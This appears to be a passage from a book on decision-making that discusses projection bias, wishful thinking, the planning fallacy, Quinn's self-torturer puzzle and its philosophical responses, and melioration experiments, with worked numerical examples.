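Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, tested this with 200 employees of banks, shops, a hospital and other workplaces in Amsterdam. A researcher promised to bring each of them a free snack in a week, at a stated time, and asked which one they would want. The healthy options were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones were crisps, coated nuts and two chocolate bars. Half the employees chose just after lunch, when they were full, and half chose in the late afternoon, when most would be hungry. Within each half, 50 expected the snack after lunch and 50 expected it in the late afternoon. When the researcher came back, she let everyone choose again.

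| When choosing ahead | When eating | Chose unhealthy a week ahead | Chose unhealthy on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 92% |
| Hungry | Full | 42% | 82% |
| Full | Hungry | 56% | 88% |
| Full | Full | 26% | 70% |

The last column follows from the numbers who changed their minds. (One table in the paper implies 44% and 54% for the middle groups' advance choices, but its text and significance tests fit the figures here.)

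People allowed for their future appetite, as those who expected to be hungry chose more chocolate and crisps than those who expected to be full. But being hungry at the time of choosing also raised the share of unhealthy choices by 16 to 22 percentage points. The researchers varied hunger only through the time of day, so tiredness may account for part of this effect, though current tiredness is no better a guide than current hunger to what someone will want next week.

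The change between the two choices has another cause. People who were hungry both times could predict their later appetite from their current one, yet the share choosing an unhealthy snack still rose from 78% to 92%. Among those who were full both times, it rose from 26% to 70%. Read and van Leeuwen attribute this to present bias. In their example, a healthy option is worth 25 in the period when it arrives and 200 in the next, and an unhealthy one is worth 100 in each. With β = 0.5, which halves the value of anything after the current period, the unhealthy option is worth more on the day, by 150 to 125. A period earlier, β halves all these values, and the healthy option is worth more, by 112.5 to 100. Someone can correctly forecast this change in her preference and still plan on the apple, hoping that she will show more restraint when the time comes.

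### Part of the way to tomorrow's tastes

Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, turned the first effect into a formula. Projection bias means predicting future wants as if they were closer to present wants than they will be. If u(c, s) is what a person gets from consuming c in state s, and she is now in state s′, she predicts

ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α)u(c, s) + αu(c, s′)

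When α is 0 she predicts correctly, and when α is 1 she expects to feel exactly as she does now.

Suppose a snack is worth 10 to her when she is hungry and 2 when she is full, an apple is worth 4 whether she is hungry or full, and her forecasts give her current state a weight of α = 0.4. If she is hungry now and will be full when she eats, she predicts that the snack will be worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2, so she orders it and later wishes she had ordered the apple. If she is full now and will be hungry later, she predicts 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8. This is too low, but the error does no harm because she still correctly chooses the snack.

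The Amsterdam figures allow a rough estimate of α. If the groups whose appetite was the same both times show what people would choose with an accurate forecast, the hungry people who expected to be full fell short of a complete adjustment by 16/52, or about 0.31, and the full people who expected to be hungry fell short by 22/52, or about 0.42. These fractions are based on shares of people, not utilities, so they only roughly indicate the size of α.

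An experiment with coffee mugs gives a similar figure. People who owned a mug asked $6.37 for it on average, and people without one would pay $1.85. The researchers then paid participants for accurately guessing the other group's price. Owners guessed that buyers would pay $3.93, and buyers guessed that owners would ask $4.39. Each guess was a little over halfway from the guessers' own average price to the other group's. But these participants were predicting other people, who may differ from them in more than whether they own a mug.

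Loewenstein and colleagues also cite evidence on illness. Healthy people rated life on dialysis at 0.39, on a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health, while dialysis patients rated their own lives at 0.56. Part of the gap could come from the two groups using the scale differently, although making the scale more precise widened it. Another study followed patients for a year as they waited for a kidney. Those who got one later reported a worse life than they had expected, and those who did not reported a better one. Noise may be an exception, because people expect to get used to it but often become more irritated.

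### A saver who gets used to spending

The formula gives another reason a saver may not keep to her plan. Loewenstein and colleagues apply it to habits, where a person enjoys only what she consumes above the level she is used to. A saver with projection bias knows that spending more will raise that level but underestimates how much this will matter to her.

Suppose she has 100 units for three years, earns no interest and does not discount. Her enjoyment is the logarithm of her consumption minus her habit. The habit starts at zero and moves halfway each year towards what she has just consumed. With α = 0.5, the amounts are:

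| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan | 16.7 | 30.6 | 52.8 |
| Her plan in year 1 | 21.4 | 31.6 | 47.0 |
| What she consumes | 21.4 | 32.8 | 45.9 |

She spends too much in the first year because she doesn't see how much harder to please the spending will make her. By the second year her habit has grown as much as she expected, but it matters more to her than she predicted, so she spends more than she planned. Loewenstein and colleagues prove that she will revise her spending upward in this way over three years for most of the utility functions economists use, provided she is building a habit rather than breaking one.

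To an observer, she looks like Strotz's saver with a falling discount rate. Locking up her savings would help her too, but she would see no reason to do it, because each year she believes her new plan is right.

### Coats, convertibles and cinema tickets

A tent or a car lasts for years, so how much someone wants it today should hardly affect whether she buys it. Suppose a tent will last for 50 days of use and costs as much as 220 units of other enjoyment. A day with it is worth 4 on average, so it is worth 200 in total and she should leave it in the shop. On a fine day, a day's camping seems worth 6. With α = 0.4 she values the tent at

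50 × 4 + 0.4 × 50 × (6 − 4) = 240

and buys it. On a dull day, when camping seems worth 2, she values it at 160.

With only one chance to buy, a shopper like this is as likely to miss a good tent as to buy a bad one. But shoppers usually have several chances, and undoing a purchase is harder than making one. If half of all days are fine and she passes the shop on five separate days, she ends up with the tent with probability 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%. On average, then, projection bias makes people buy too many durable goods.

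Returned goods offer a way to test this. *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders* (Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang, 2007) studied orders for cold-weather items. When the temperature on the day of the order was 30°F (about 17°C) lower, buyers were 3.95% more likely to return the item (about 104 returns for every 100 at the warmer temperature). The effect is small, but if people ordered coats on cold days because they had found out that they needed one, they should have returned fewer of them.

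Busse, Pope and colleagues (2015) studied a larger purchase, cars, using more than 40 million vehicle transactions in *The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases*. NBER's summary of the working paper, *Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets* (2012), reports that buyers were more likely to choose a convertible in warm or sunny weather and a four-wheel drive after a snowstorm. According to *Weather matters when buying a home or car* (2012), a change from overcast to clear skies cut sales of black vehicles by 5.6%, and a swimming pool could add $1,600 more to the price of a house sold in summer than in winter.

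Some of this could have more ordinary explanations. For example, a man who has already decided on a convertible may wait for a sunny day to try one out. Busse and colleagues considered several such explanations and found that none fully accounted for the results. But they could not distinguish projection bias from salience, in which sunshine draws the buyer's attention to the folding roof without changing her forecast of her own tastes.

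Buchheim and Kolaska studied advance ticket sales for an outdoor cinema because the weather at the time of ordering plainly should not affect them. Each ticket was valid for one future showing, and customers could look up the forecast for that evening. They still bought more tickets when the weather was good as they ordered. Here too, something other than projection bias could explain the result, since customers may have expected the good weather to last.

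In *Something in the Air* (2018), Tom Chang, Wei Huang and Yongxiang Wang found the same pattern for health insurance in China. A rise of one standard deviation in the day's air pollution increased sales by 7.2%. If pollution then fell by the same amount during the free cancellation period, buyers were 4.0% more likely to cancel.

The evidence from grocery shopping itself is weaker than its fame suggests. Loewenstein and colleagues cite two studies that support the advice against shopping hungry. A later and widely reported study, *Fattening Fasting* (2013) by Aner Tal and Brian Wansink, also supported it, but the journal retracted the paper in 2018 after Wansink's university could not confirm the results from the original data.

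### When today's feeling is a good clue

It is often sensible to use present wants to predict future ones. A woman who loves walking by the sea in January will probably still love it in December. Gabaix and Laibson extend their model of blurred forecasts so that the agent can use such evidence. In the extended model, the value of a reward has an average level, a persistent part and a temporary part. The agent knows what the reward is worth to her now, but not how much of that value will last.

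Let V be the variance of the reward's value, N the variance of the error in her impression of its future value, and C the covariance between its present and future values. Her best estimate starts from the average and adjusts it for both her impression and the present value. The weight on the present value is

π = CN / [V(V + N) − C²]

The weight is zero if present and future values are unrelated, because C is then zero. If they are related, the weight grows as her impression of the future gets noisier. People who foresee a reward poorly should therefore seem more impatient and rely more on how they feel now.

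The snack is worth 10 to a hungry person and 2 to a full one. If she is in each state half the time, its average value is 6 and V is 16. Let N also be 16. If her appetite today doesn't predict her appetite next week, she should give it no weight. Her impression gets a weight of one half, so her average forecast for a time when she will be full is 4, whether or not she is hungry now. Suppose instead she believes that appetite persists, with C = 8. The weight on the present is then about 0.29, and her average forecast for the same time is 5.4 if she is hungry now and 3.1 if she is full.

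The true value is 2, so all these forecasts are too high. A forecast of 4 is the best she can do with a blurred view, but hunger adds another 1.4 because she mistakes a passing feeling for a lasting one. When she is full, the same mistake moves her forecast closer to 2.

This suggests how to distinguish an error from sound inference. A person who uses her present feelings correctly will still make mistakes, but nobody could predict their direction from how she felt when she made the forecast. If somebody could, she should have corrected for it herself. By that standard, the office workers made an error, because the researcher had told them when the snack would arrive, and hunger on one afternoon doesn't predict hunger after lunch a week later. Car buyers make the same error, since one sunny day is almost no evidence about the next ten summers.

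A cinema customer who orders a ticket for tomorrow has better reason to rely on today's weather, because fine weather often lasts a day or two. If she makes a mistake, it is trusting the view from her window over the published forecast. The healthy person imagining dialysis has the best excuse, because she has never experienced it and may have little to go on besides how she feels today.

### Eating before you shop

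Changing the state in which people choose is more promising than telling them about their future state. The office workers already knew theirs, and that did not remove the bias. A shopper who eats first is not hungry when she chooses, and she won't be hungry for most of the week she is buying for. Loewenstein and colleagues note that people may know they overbuy when hungry and plan around it, yet still misjudge each item in the shop. Someone who knows this about herself has a reason to commit herself that the saver in the table lacked.

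A right to cancel can also work, as long as the feeling passes before the right expires. Three days is long enough for hunger to pass, but perhaps not a heatwave. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Seduction of a Sunny Day* reports that the researchers who studied car sales also suggested that laws could give sellers an incentive to put buyers in a "cool" state of mind before a large purchase. The incentive would presumably need to be strong for dealers who profit from sunny days.

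Waiting for a better moment to decide, as a hungry shopper can, won't help people forecast slow changes such as illness. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a study in which healthy people gave estimates closer to patients' own ratings after thinking carefully about how people adapt. Asking them to think about the parts of life that illness doesn't affect made their estimates worse, though the exercise sounds similar.

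### Wanting something to be true

Projection bias distorts forecasts of how good an outcome will be, but a present want can also distort how likely the outcome seems. The woman choosing between a trip worth 100 now and one worth 115 next month should wait if the later trip has a 90% chance of going ahead, because it is then worth 103.5. If she longs to leave and persuades herself that the chance is only 85%, the later trip seems worth 97.8 and she takes the earlier one. Her tastes and her discount rate are the same in both cases. Someone deciding whether an act she already wants is also morally right can distort her estimates in the same way.

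In *Optimal Expectations* (2005), Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker explain why such beliefs might survive. People enjoy looking forward to good things, so an optimistic belief brings pleasure before the outcome is known, but it also leads to worse decisions. In their model, a person's beliefs strike the best balance between this pleasure and the harm from worse decisions.

A simplified version shows why the best belief is never exactly accurate. Suppose the true chance of success is 0.5. Hope is worth 2 units for each unit of probability, and acting on a belief that is wrong by x loses 10x² units. If she overestimates her chance by 0.01, she gains 0.02 in hope and loses only 0.001 through worse decisions, because such a small error seldom changes what anyone does. The best overestimate is 0.1, which gains 0.2 and loses 0.1. At 0.2 the gain and loss are equal, and beyond that she would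 be better off with the truth.

A belief would not comfort someone who knew she had picked it for comfort, so it is odd to say that people pick beliefs this way. Brunnermeier and Parker's theory doesn't require her to do this knowingly, but they don't specify what process would find the balance between comfort and accuracy.

In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (2024), Jan Engelmann, Maël Lebreton and colleagues tested whether people think wishfully under threat. In five experiments, 1,116 participants had to identify patterns, some of which meant they might get an electric shock or lose money. They were less likely to identify the threatening patterns correctly, and the effect was larger when the patterns were more ambiguous. Wishful thinking disappeared when the patterns meant possible gains instead of losses.

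The last result fits relief from anxiety better than it fits a general taste for hope, which should make people see winning patterns too. This also limits how far the experiments apply to patience. They support the idea that a person may fail to see a danger she dreads, and so put off the dentist, but they give little reason to think that she will exaggerate her chance of a pleasant trip. The experiments also tested quick judgements about pictures, which are very different from forecasts about next year.

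Paying participants more for accuracy reduced wishful thinking when extra effort could make the pattern clearer, but not when the evidence stayed ambiguous however hard they looked. Someone who hopes a lump is harmless may therefore benefit more from a clear test than from being told to be realistic.

### The thesis that takes three more weeks

People are often too optimistic about how long their own work will take. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross measured it in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994) by asking 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days and took about 55. Even when they assumed everything would go as badly as it could, they predicted an average of 49 days.

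The naive agent with a report due in four Saturdays also finishes late, but she knows how long a report takes and is wrong only about her future willingness to start. These students may have been wrong about how long the work would take. A student who underestimates the work can put off her thesis to see a film this week even if she has no present bias, because she believes she has plenty of time.

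People can underestimate how long a task will take even when they have no wish to finish early. A student predicting when she will finish may imagine working through each chapter in turn and leave out interruptions such as illness or a broken laptop. Buehler, Griffin and Heather MacDonald later found signs that wanting to finish early also matters. Taxpayers who expected a refund predicted much earlier filing dates than those who did not, but the two groups' actual filing dates differed far less. In a laboratory task, a reward for finishing fast made people's predictions more optimistic without making them correspondingly faster.

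A manager who offers a bonus for early completion may therefore get a worse forecast, and a bonus for an accurate forecast is a safer way to learn when the work will be done. Past experience can also improve forecasts, but only if people apply it to the current task. In the 1994 research, thinking about earlier assignments was not enough to remove the optimism, since people could blame the last delay on bad luck. The bias went away when they also had to describe how the current task could turn out like the earlier ones. Observers who predicted someone else's finishing time tended to overestimate how long the work would take.

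## A patient who accepts one small harm at a time

The hungry shopper and the student with the late thesis both make bad forecasts, but a person can also end up badly off after forecasting everything correctly. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined such a patient and called him the self-torturer.

### A thousand steps, each worth taking

In Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990), the patient agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through her body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Once a week she can leave the dial where it is or earn $10,000 by moving it up one setting. She can never turn it down. The current rises so little each time that she can't feel the difference between adjacent settings, but she can between settings that are far apart. By the end she would gladly hand back all $10 million to be at 0 again. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*,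 adds that the pain lasts for the rest of her life, so it can ruin her life without being very intense at any one moment.

At setting 300, for example, she can reason that setting 301 feels just the same and comes with another $10,000, so she should move up. She can reason this way every week, and if she always acts on it, she reaches setting 1,000 after about 19 years.

The patient prefers setting 1 to setting 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, but she also prefers 0 to 1,000. Economists call such preferences intransitive. No utility function can represent them, because each setting would need a higher utility than the one before it, and the last would need a lower utility than the first.

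None of the causes in the earlier cases has to be present. The patient may care equally about every year of her life. She runs no risk of losing the money, and she can try all the settings each week before she chooses, so she knows how each one feels. She can also see from the start where the process ends, unlike a chess player who loses because she cannot see the end of the game.

Quinn thought that most people are in a similar position, since they like to eat but also care about their appearance. White passes a doughnut shop on his way to the train. However many doughnuts he has already eaten, one more would make practically no difference to his weight, health or bank balance, but eating one every day would make a difference.

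### Putting a price on each step

A defender of expected utility will say that the patient has left something out of her calculation. Suppose, for illustration, that each $10,000 adds 1 unit to her utility and a lifetime of pain at setting n lowers it by n²/600 units.

| Setting | Money | Pain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 150 | 150 | 37.5 | 112.5 |
| 300 | 300 | 150 | 150 |
| 600 | 600 | 600 | 0 |
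| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,667 | −667 |

She does best if she stops at 300. The next step brings 1 unit of money and adds 601/600 units of pain, so taking it leaves her about $17 worse off. The last step adds 3.3 units of pain and leaves her about $23,000 worse off. She misses these losses because she counts a difference in pain as zero whenever she can't feel it.

Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, reply that Quinn's argument goes wrong in assuming that a step does the patient no harm if she can't feel the difference. Suppose she tries each setting many times, in different orders, and describes how it feels. Because she describes the lowest and highest settings differently, the frequency of her descriptions must change between some adjacent settings. She might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next 4% of the time. That is evidence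 that the higher setting hurts slightly more on average, even if no single comparison reveals it. She should therefore subtract something for the added pain of each step, and at some setting this will be more than the money is worth.

The philosophers Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman raise several objections in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012). One is that the patient may care only about how she feels now, and a record of what she would say on other occasions is not part of that. This objection seems weak for someone who will wear the device for decades. A rise from 3.7% to 4% would mean about one more moderately painful day a year, which she has good reason to care about.

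Tenenbaum and Raffman's example of smoking is harder to answer. Suppose each cigarette has a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting a cancer, whatever the person has smoked before. Someone who smokes 20 a day for about 14 years then has a 63% chance of cancer, but every cigarette offers the same pleasure for the same small risk. If the first is worth it, so is every later one, so under expected utility theory a person with stable tastes may smoke either all of them or none. Tenenbaum and Raffman think it is plainly reasonable to smoke a few and then stop. A defender can reply that someone who finds the total risk unacceptable has given too little weight to the single risk. That reply is consistent, but it implies that a parent who wouldn't accept the total risk of many short car trips without strapping the child in must not make even one.

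Tenenbaum and Raffman also describe Barry, a man whose bad back hurts as much as one of the device's higher settings. Researchers offer him $100,000 for a single injection that will make his back imperceptibly worse. Surely he may accept, even if a self-torturer in the same pain ought to stop. Under the principle they call non-segmentation, a choice can be reasonable on its own even though a person must refuse it at some point in a series. Expected utility theory cannot allow this if the outcomes are the same.

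How much the example proves depends on the setting. Near 300, on the figures above, accepting one more step for $10,000 is a mistake equivalent to losing $17, which is too small for anyone's intuition to detect. Near 1,000, the theory implies that a person should refuse $30,000 to avoid a change she can't feel, which is much harder to believe.

### Ignoring what looks the same

Any defence of the standard theory also has to explain why the patient's reasoning seems sensible. Voorhoeve and Binmore (2006), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, suggest that the reasoning comes from a useful shortcut. People often compare two options one feature at a time. If the options are nearly alike in one respect and clearly different in another, they ignore the first and decide on the second. For example, a buyer choosing between two houses at almost the same price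 picks the nicer one, which is usually the right choice.

Settings 300 and 301 cause similar pain but differ in money, so the shortcut leads the patient to choose 301. Settings 0 and 1,000 differ greatly in both, so she has to weigh pain against money, and she prefers 0. The shortcut fails because the small differences in pain it ignores add up. A house buyer who raised her limit after every viewing by an amount too small to notice would have the same problem.

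This explains how someone could make the mistake, but it does not prove that the patient has. If unfelt differences in pain don't matter, she is right to ignore them, and her preferences are still circular.

### Projects with no exact limit

Tenenbaum and Raffman accept all the patient's preferences and find the fault in her pattern of choices. They call writing a book a vague project, because the writer has to work on it many times but doesn't have to work on any particular afternoon. If she puts down the newspaper at four o'clock to write, she could have read one more article and still finished the book, but if she always reads one more, she will never finish. Rationality requires her to do enough work overall, so a pattern of choices can be irrational even though no single choice in it is.

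The self-torturer has two such projects, making a good sum of money and living a life fairly free of pain. If she goes to setting 1,000, she fails in the second. To succeed in both, she must be allowed to stop at some setting, even though she would prefer the next one wherever she stops.

A man who needs milk and passes seven shops on his way home can skip any of the first six, but if he skips them all, he must stop at the seventh. The self-torturer, by contrast, never reaches a step where she must stop. Her knowledge of the series also matters. Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine a patient who forgets each step and has no reason to expect another. He ends up in the same agony, but it is hard to say what he did wrong.

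White thinks that this permission to stop is too loose. If a nearby power plant were leaking radiation, and staying in his office to write would shorten his life considerably, he obviously ought to leave. Writing belongs to a vague project, but leaving would not set that project back, because he can write at home. The natural rule for such cases is to take an option that greatly benefits one project when the alternative makes no appreciable difference to any project. But under the same rule, the self-torturer should take the money every week. Tenenbaum and Raffman agree that the permission has limits, since nobody may go on typing while a loved one is in a burning building, but White finds that they do not explain where those limits lie.

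Elson (2016), in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, doubts that the example gives any reason to revise the theory of choice. In the paradox of the heap (the sorites), adding one grain of sand never turns a pile that isn't a heap into a heap, so it seems that no number of grains can make one. Everybody agrees that this reasoning is mistaken, but philosophers dispute where the mistake lies. If "an acceptable amount of pain" is vague in the way "heap" is, the self-torturer may be making the same mistake, and her case would be a puzzle about vagueness that theories of rational choice need not solve.

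### Stopping at a planned point

Quinn himself proposed that the patient choose a reasonable stopping point before she starts and then stop there. To choose it, White uses a method from the philosopher Erik Carlson, in which the patient should plan to stop at the highest setting that she considers at least as good as every lower one. Suppose she ignores differences in pain between settings fewer than ten steps apart and otherwise uses the values in the table. She is indifferent between 305 and 295, but she would rather be at 296 than at 306, so she should plan to stop at 305. If she can't tell how she would rank settings so close together, she can consider only every fiftieth one. She may then be sure that 300 is better than everything below it, and that 350 is not.

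When she gets to 305, however, she still prefers 306. On the standard view, she should do whatever is best from now on, and a decision she made years ago is no reason to forgo $10,000. If deciding to do something were enough to make it reasonable, anyone could make a foolish act reasonable by deciding on it.

According to White, Quinn answered that a reasonable strategy "that correctly anticipated all facts (including facts about preferences) still binds". The patient knew at the start that she would want to go on at 305, so she has learned nothing that could justify changing her plan. This fact distinguishes her from someone who drops a plan because he learns something new, but it does not explain why an old plan should outweigh a present preference.

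The philosopher Edward McClennen offered a practical reason in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He distinguished three ways to handle a series of choices. A myopic agent does what she prefers at each step. A sophisticated agent, like Strotz's consistent planner, considers only plans she expects to be willing to carry out. A resolute agent adopts the best plan and carries it out because she adopted it, even if she later prefers to abandon it. McClennen argued that resolute agents do better. A resolute agent would stop at 305 on her own, saving the $50,000 that an agent who could not trust herself to stop might have to pay a locksmith to jam the dial there.

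Critics reply that being resolute can be useful even if not every resolute act is rational. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) illustrates this. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that would make you ill for a day. You will be paid before you have to drink, and you are free to change your mind. A resolute agent can form the intention, collect the money and drink. But by the afternoon she already has the money, and it is hard to see what reason she has left to make herself ill.

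The sophisticated patient may not need the locksmith. Suppose again that she can't feel a difference of fewer than ten steps. At 990 she can foresee that if she moves up once, she will go on to 1,000, where she can feel the difference and is less happy with the result, so she would stop at 990. Knowing that, she would stop at 980 for the same reason, and so on down to 300. At 290, however, moving up leads to 300, which she likes better, so she advances to 300 and stops there without willpower or a device. But she has to predict what she would do at 70 different settings, and a person who is unsure of even a few of them can't rely on the result.

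### Regret and resolutions

Michael Bratman starts from the limits of real agents. Verbeek (2007) explains in *Rational Self-Commitment* that people cannot think everything through at the moment of action, so they settle some things in advance and build on those decisions. A professor who has decided to attend a conference stops considering the faculty meeting on the same day and starts thinking about which train to take. Plans are useful in this way only if people don't reconsider them without new information.

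In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman adds a condition about regret. An agent may keep to a plan against her present preference if she reasonably expects to regret dropping it and not to regret keeping it. The condition gives different answers in the two puzzles. Nobody who skipped the toxin after being paid would regret it, so Bratman's agent does not drink. But he argues that the self-torturer should expect to go all the way to 1,000, and to regret it, if she passes her planned stopping point.

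Tenenbaum and Raffman ask why she should expect that. Suppose she planned to stop at 25 but stops at 26. She is richer, feels no different, and has nothing to regret. A rational patient knows that 1,000 is unacceptable and can stop before it, so whether a patient slides that far depends on her psychology. Many people may well do so, and Ainslie's personal rules depend on the same kind of prediction. The patient in the calculation above would slide only from 300 to 310, and her regret over those ten steps would amount to only about $1,700.

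Richard Holton, in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), emphasizes not reconsidering a decision. He defines a resolution as an intention that someone forms partly to withstand desires she expects to have later. Weakness of will, for him, is being too ready to revise resolutions, and willpower is the ability to keep them. At 305, a patient with such a resolution doesn't reconsider whether to stop, since she might well turn the dial if she did. She does this without persuading herself that she prefers 305 to 306. Holton argues that a habit of not reconsidering can be rational even when reconsidering would lead to a reasonable change of mind.

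The habit of not reconsidering must allow exceptions. If a new painkiller made setting 400 comfortable, for example, the patient ought to think again. The habit is also hard to keep when someone offers the patient $10,000 every week to try the next setting.

Verbeek defends planning with the example of a modern Ulysses, who is walking home past a bar called the Sirens. He wants dinner with Penelope and a good night's sleep, but he knows he will want a beer when his friends call to him. Elster would advise him to take another route. Verbeek thinks that deciding to go home can be enough, because Ulysses has reason to distrust a judgement he makes at the last minute. Verbeek contrasts him with an 11-year-old boy who finds girls repulsive and has noticed that older boys do not. The boy should not resolve to avoid girls for life, because he expects his later judgement to reflect a real change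 in what is good for him.

This defence works better for Ulysses than for the self-torturer. At setting 305, she has the same preferences as she had at the start and years of experience with the device, so she has no special reason to distrust her judgement.

White objects to all these remedies because a patient might never make a plan. If she assumes she will stop in time and then drifts to 1,000, she has gone wrong without breaking any resolution. Under his rule, whether or not she has planned, she may move up only if a reasonable plan made at the outset could have included that move. So at 305 she must compare 306 with 305 and with every other setting where she could have stopped. The rule also applies after a lapse, so if she has already drifted to 400, she should stop there.

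White thinks 296 still matters to a patient at 305, even though she can't go back, because she foresaw the whole series and is responsible for all of it, including the steps she has already taken. He limits the rule to cases where a person could have planned ahead and nothing unforeseen has changed. Douglas Portmore also separates the two questions in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, arguing that even if moving up always satisfies her preferences better than staying, it need not follow that she always ought to move up.

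### Which self has authority?

Ulysses wants one thing as he leaves the office and another outside the bar. Verbeek sides with the earlier Ulysses because his judgement is better. But suppose both judge equally well. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), the English philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that a rational person is equally concerned for all parts of her life. A later pleasure may deserve less weight because it is uncertain, but not just because it is later. On this view, neither self has authority over the other. Both should count tonight's beer and tomorrow's tiredness at their full value, and go home if that gives the higher total.

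In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit argued that a theory of self-interest cannot easily defend this position. Under that theory, a person should give equal weight to all times but may give more weight to herself than to other people. If she may ask why she should care about a pain that isn't hers, she may also ask why she should care now about a pain that isn't happening now, a difficulty Sidgwick had already noticed. Parfit proposed a rival, the present-aim theory, in which what a person has most reason to do depends on what she wants or values at the time. Under this theory, Ulysses has most reason to go into the bar when he is standing outside it, unless getting home still matters more to him.

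Some desires can be irrational even under the present-aim theory. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his pain on every day except future Tuesdays, and would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on a Wednesday. In the version of the theory Parfit took most seriously, this desire is irrational because it draws an arbitrary line. Caring less about the distant future is less clearly arbitrary. Memories, plans and traits link a person to her later self, but these links weaken over the decades, and Parfit thought this could justify caring somewhat less about that self. Ruining her own old age might then be morally wrong, much like harming another person.

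Neither theory solves the self-torturer's problem, because her preferences don't change over time. Both at the start and at setting 305, she prefers 306 to 305 and 305 to 1,000, so her earlier self has no reason to overrule her later one. Sidgwick's principle of equal concern for all parts of her life helps only if an increase in pain matters even when she can't feel it. Otherwise, moving up one setting makes no day of her life worse, and the principle supports every step. Under the present-aim theory, the conflict remains because at a single moment she wants both the next $10,000 and a life without agony.

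### Experiments in which the better choice earns less

People sometimes lower their total reward by choosing the better option at every step. Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues (1993), in *Utility Maximization and Melioration*, call this melioration, which means taking whichever option currently yields more and ignoring how that choice affects later yields. In their example, someone gets free hamburgers and caviar. She enjoys hamburgers equally however often she eats them, but tires of caviar. If she always eats whichever she would enjoy more at the moment, she will eat caviar until it is no better than a hamburger. She would enjoy her meals more overall if she had caviar less often. Similarly, a man who works too much may find that his family life gets worse, which makes work look more attractive by comparison.

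In an experiment that Herrnstein and others published in 1986, 17 people pressed one of two keys for two cents a press and had ten minutes to earn as much as they could. After each press they had to wait before the next. The wait was always two seconds shorter after key 1, but both waits grew longer as key 1 made up more of the last ten presses. Someone who always pressed key 1 would earn only 67% as much as someone who always pressed key 2. Nobody found the best strategy, and all but one person pressed key 1 more often than key 2. More than 40% pressed it at least nine times out of ten.

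The 1993 study used six versions of a computerised "money machine". In the first, people made 150 practice choices and then 400 for money. A typical session paid about $10, and people who always maximised typically earned about 50% more than those who always meliorated. People did worse when the effect of a choice was spread over more later choices, and when a choice affected the speed of payment rather than its size. Telling them how to earn the most only partly corrected the mistake.

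In *Melioration Dominates Maximization*, Neth, Sims and Gray (2006) asked 30 students to make 800 choices each between two buttons, with a chance to win two cents each time. If h is the share of the last ten choices that went to the tempting button, that button paid out with probability 1 − 2h/3 and the other with probability 2/3 − 2h/3. The tempting button's probability of paying out was therefore always higher by 1/3. But each press of it lowered the probability of winning by 1/15 on each of the next ten choices, whichever button the student chose. On average, each press therefore added a third of a win immediately but took away two thirds of a win over the next ten choices. A student who always pressed the tempting button would expect to earn $5.33, and one who never pressed it would expect $10.67.

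Every ten choices, two of the three groups saw a forecast of what they would win if they kept choosing as before and what they could win with the best strategy.

| Period the forecast covered | Share of choices that maximised earnings | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 37.8% | $7.27 |
| Next 20 choices | 46.3% | $7.81 |
| Rest of the session | 55.2% | $8.18 |

Pressing buttons at random would have earned about $8.00, so the students without a forecast did worse than chance. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, but with only ten students in each, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers classified 20 of the 30 students as meliorators and six as maximisers.

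Later research has also questioned how general melioration is. Neth and colleagues describe experiments by Tunney and Shanks (2002) in which people maximised when their choices changed the size of the payoffs, and meliorated when their choices changed the probability of winning. Melioration was weaker when people were avoiding losses or could explore the task first. These details would matter a great deal if people were trying to work out a hidden rule, because a rule is harder to detect when each result is partly luck. It is not obvious why they would matter so much if a taste for immediate reward caused melioration.

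Neth and colleagues likewise blame limited memory and information processing. Herrnstein and colleagues allowed that motives may matter too, since a person may know that a habit harms her and still find it irresistible. Discounting probably doesn't explain the students' choices in the button task, because the delays were a few seconds and the students earned cash for the session as a whole. The students who found the best strategy also rarely went back to the tempting button. They seem to have needed only to discover how the task worked, whereas Quinn's patient understands her situation from the start.

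## A moral agent who tries to count every consequence

Someone who decides whether to break a promise by adding up all the effects of breaking it can't try out the options first, as Quinn's patient can try every setting on her dial. Most of the effects will also reach people he never meets. The British philosopher R. M. Hare gives an example in *Moral Conflicts* (1978). A father has promised his children a picnic on the river at Oxford. Then a lifelong friend arrives from Australia for the afternoon and would like the father to show him and his wife round the colleges.

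Suppose the father is a consequentialist, who thinks the right act is the one with the best consequences, counting everyone. He can easily foresee that the friend will enjoy the tour and the children will be disappointed. Like the children whose adult came back without the crayons, they may trust the next promise less. But his choice will also change what happens to strangers next year and centuries from now, and he has to count those effects too.

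### Effects throughout an infinite future

In *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), the English philosopher G. E. Moore defines a duty as the act that will cause more good to exist in the universe than any possible alternative. To know that the picnic is his duty, the father would have to know every event his choice affects "throughout an infinite future" and how good each one is. He would need the same knowledge about every alternative, including those he hasn't thought of. Moore concludes that we never have reason to suppose that an act is our duty.

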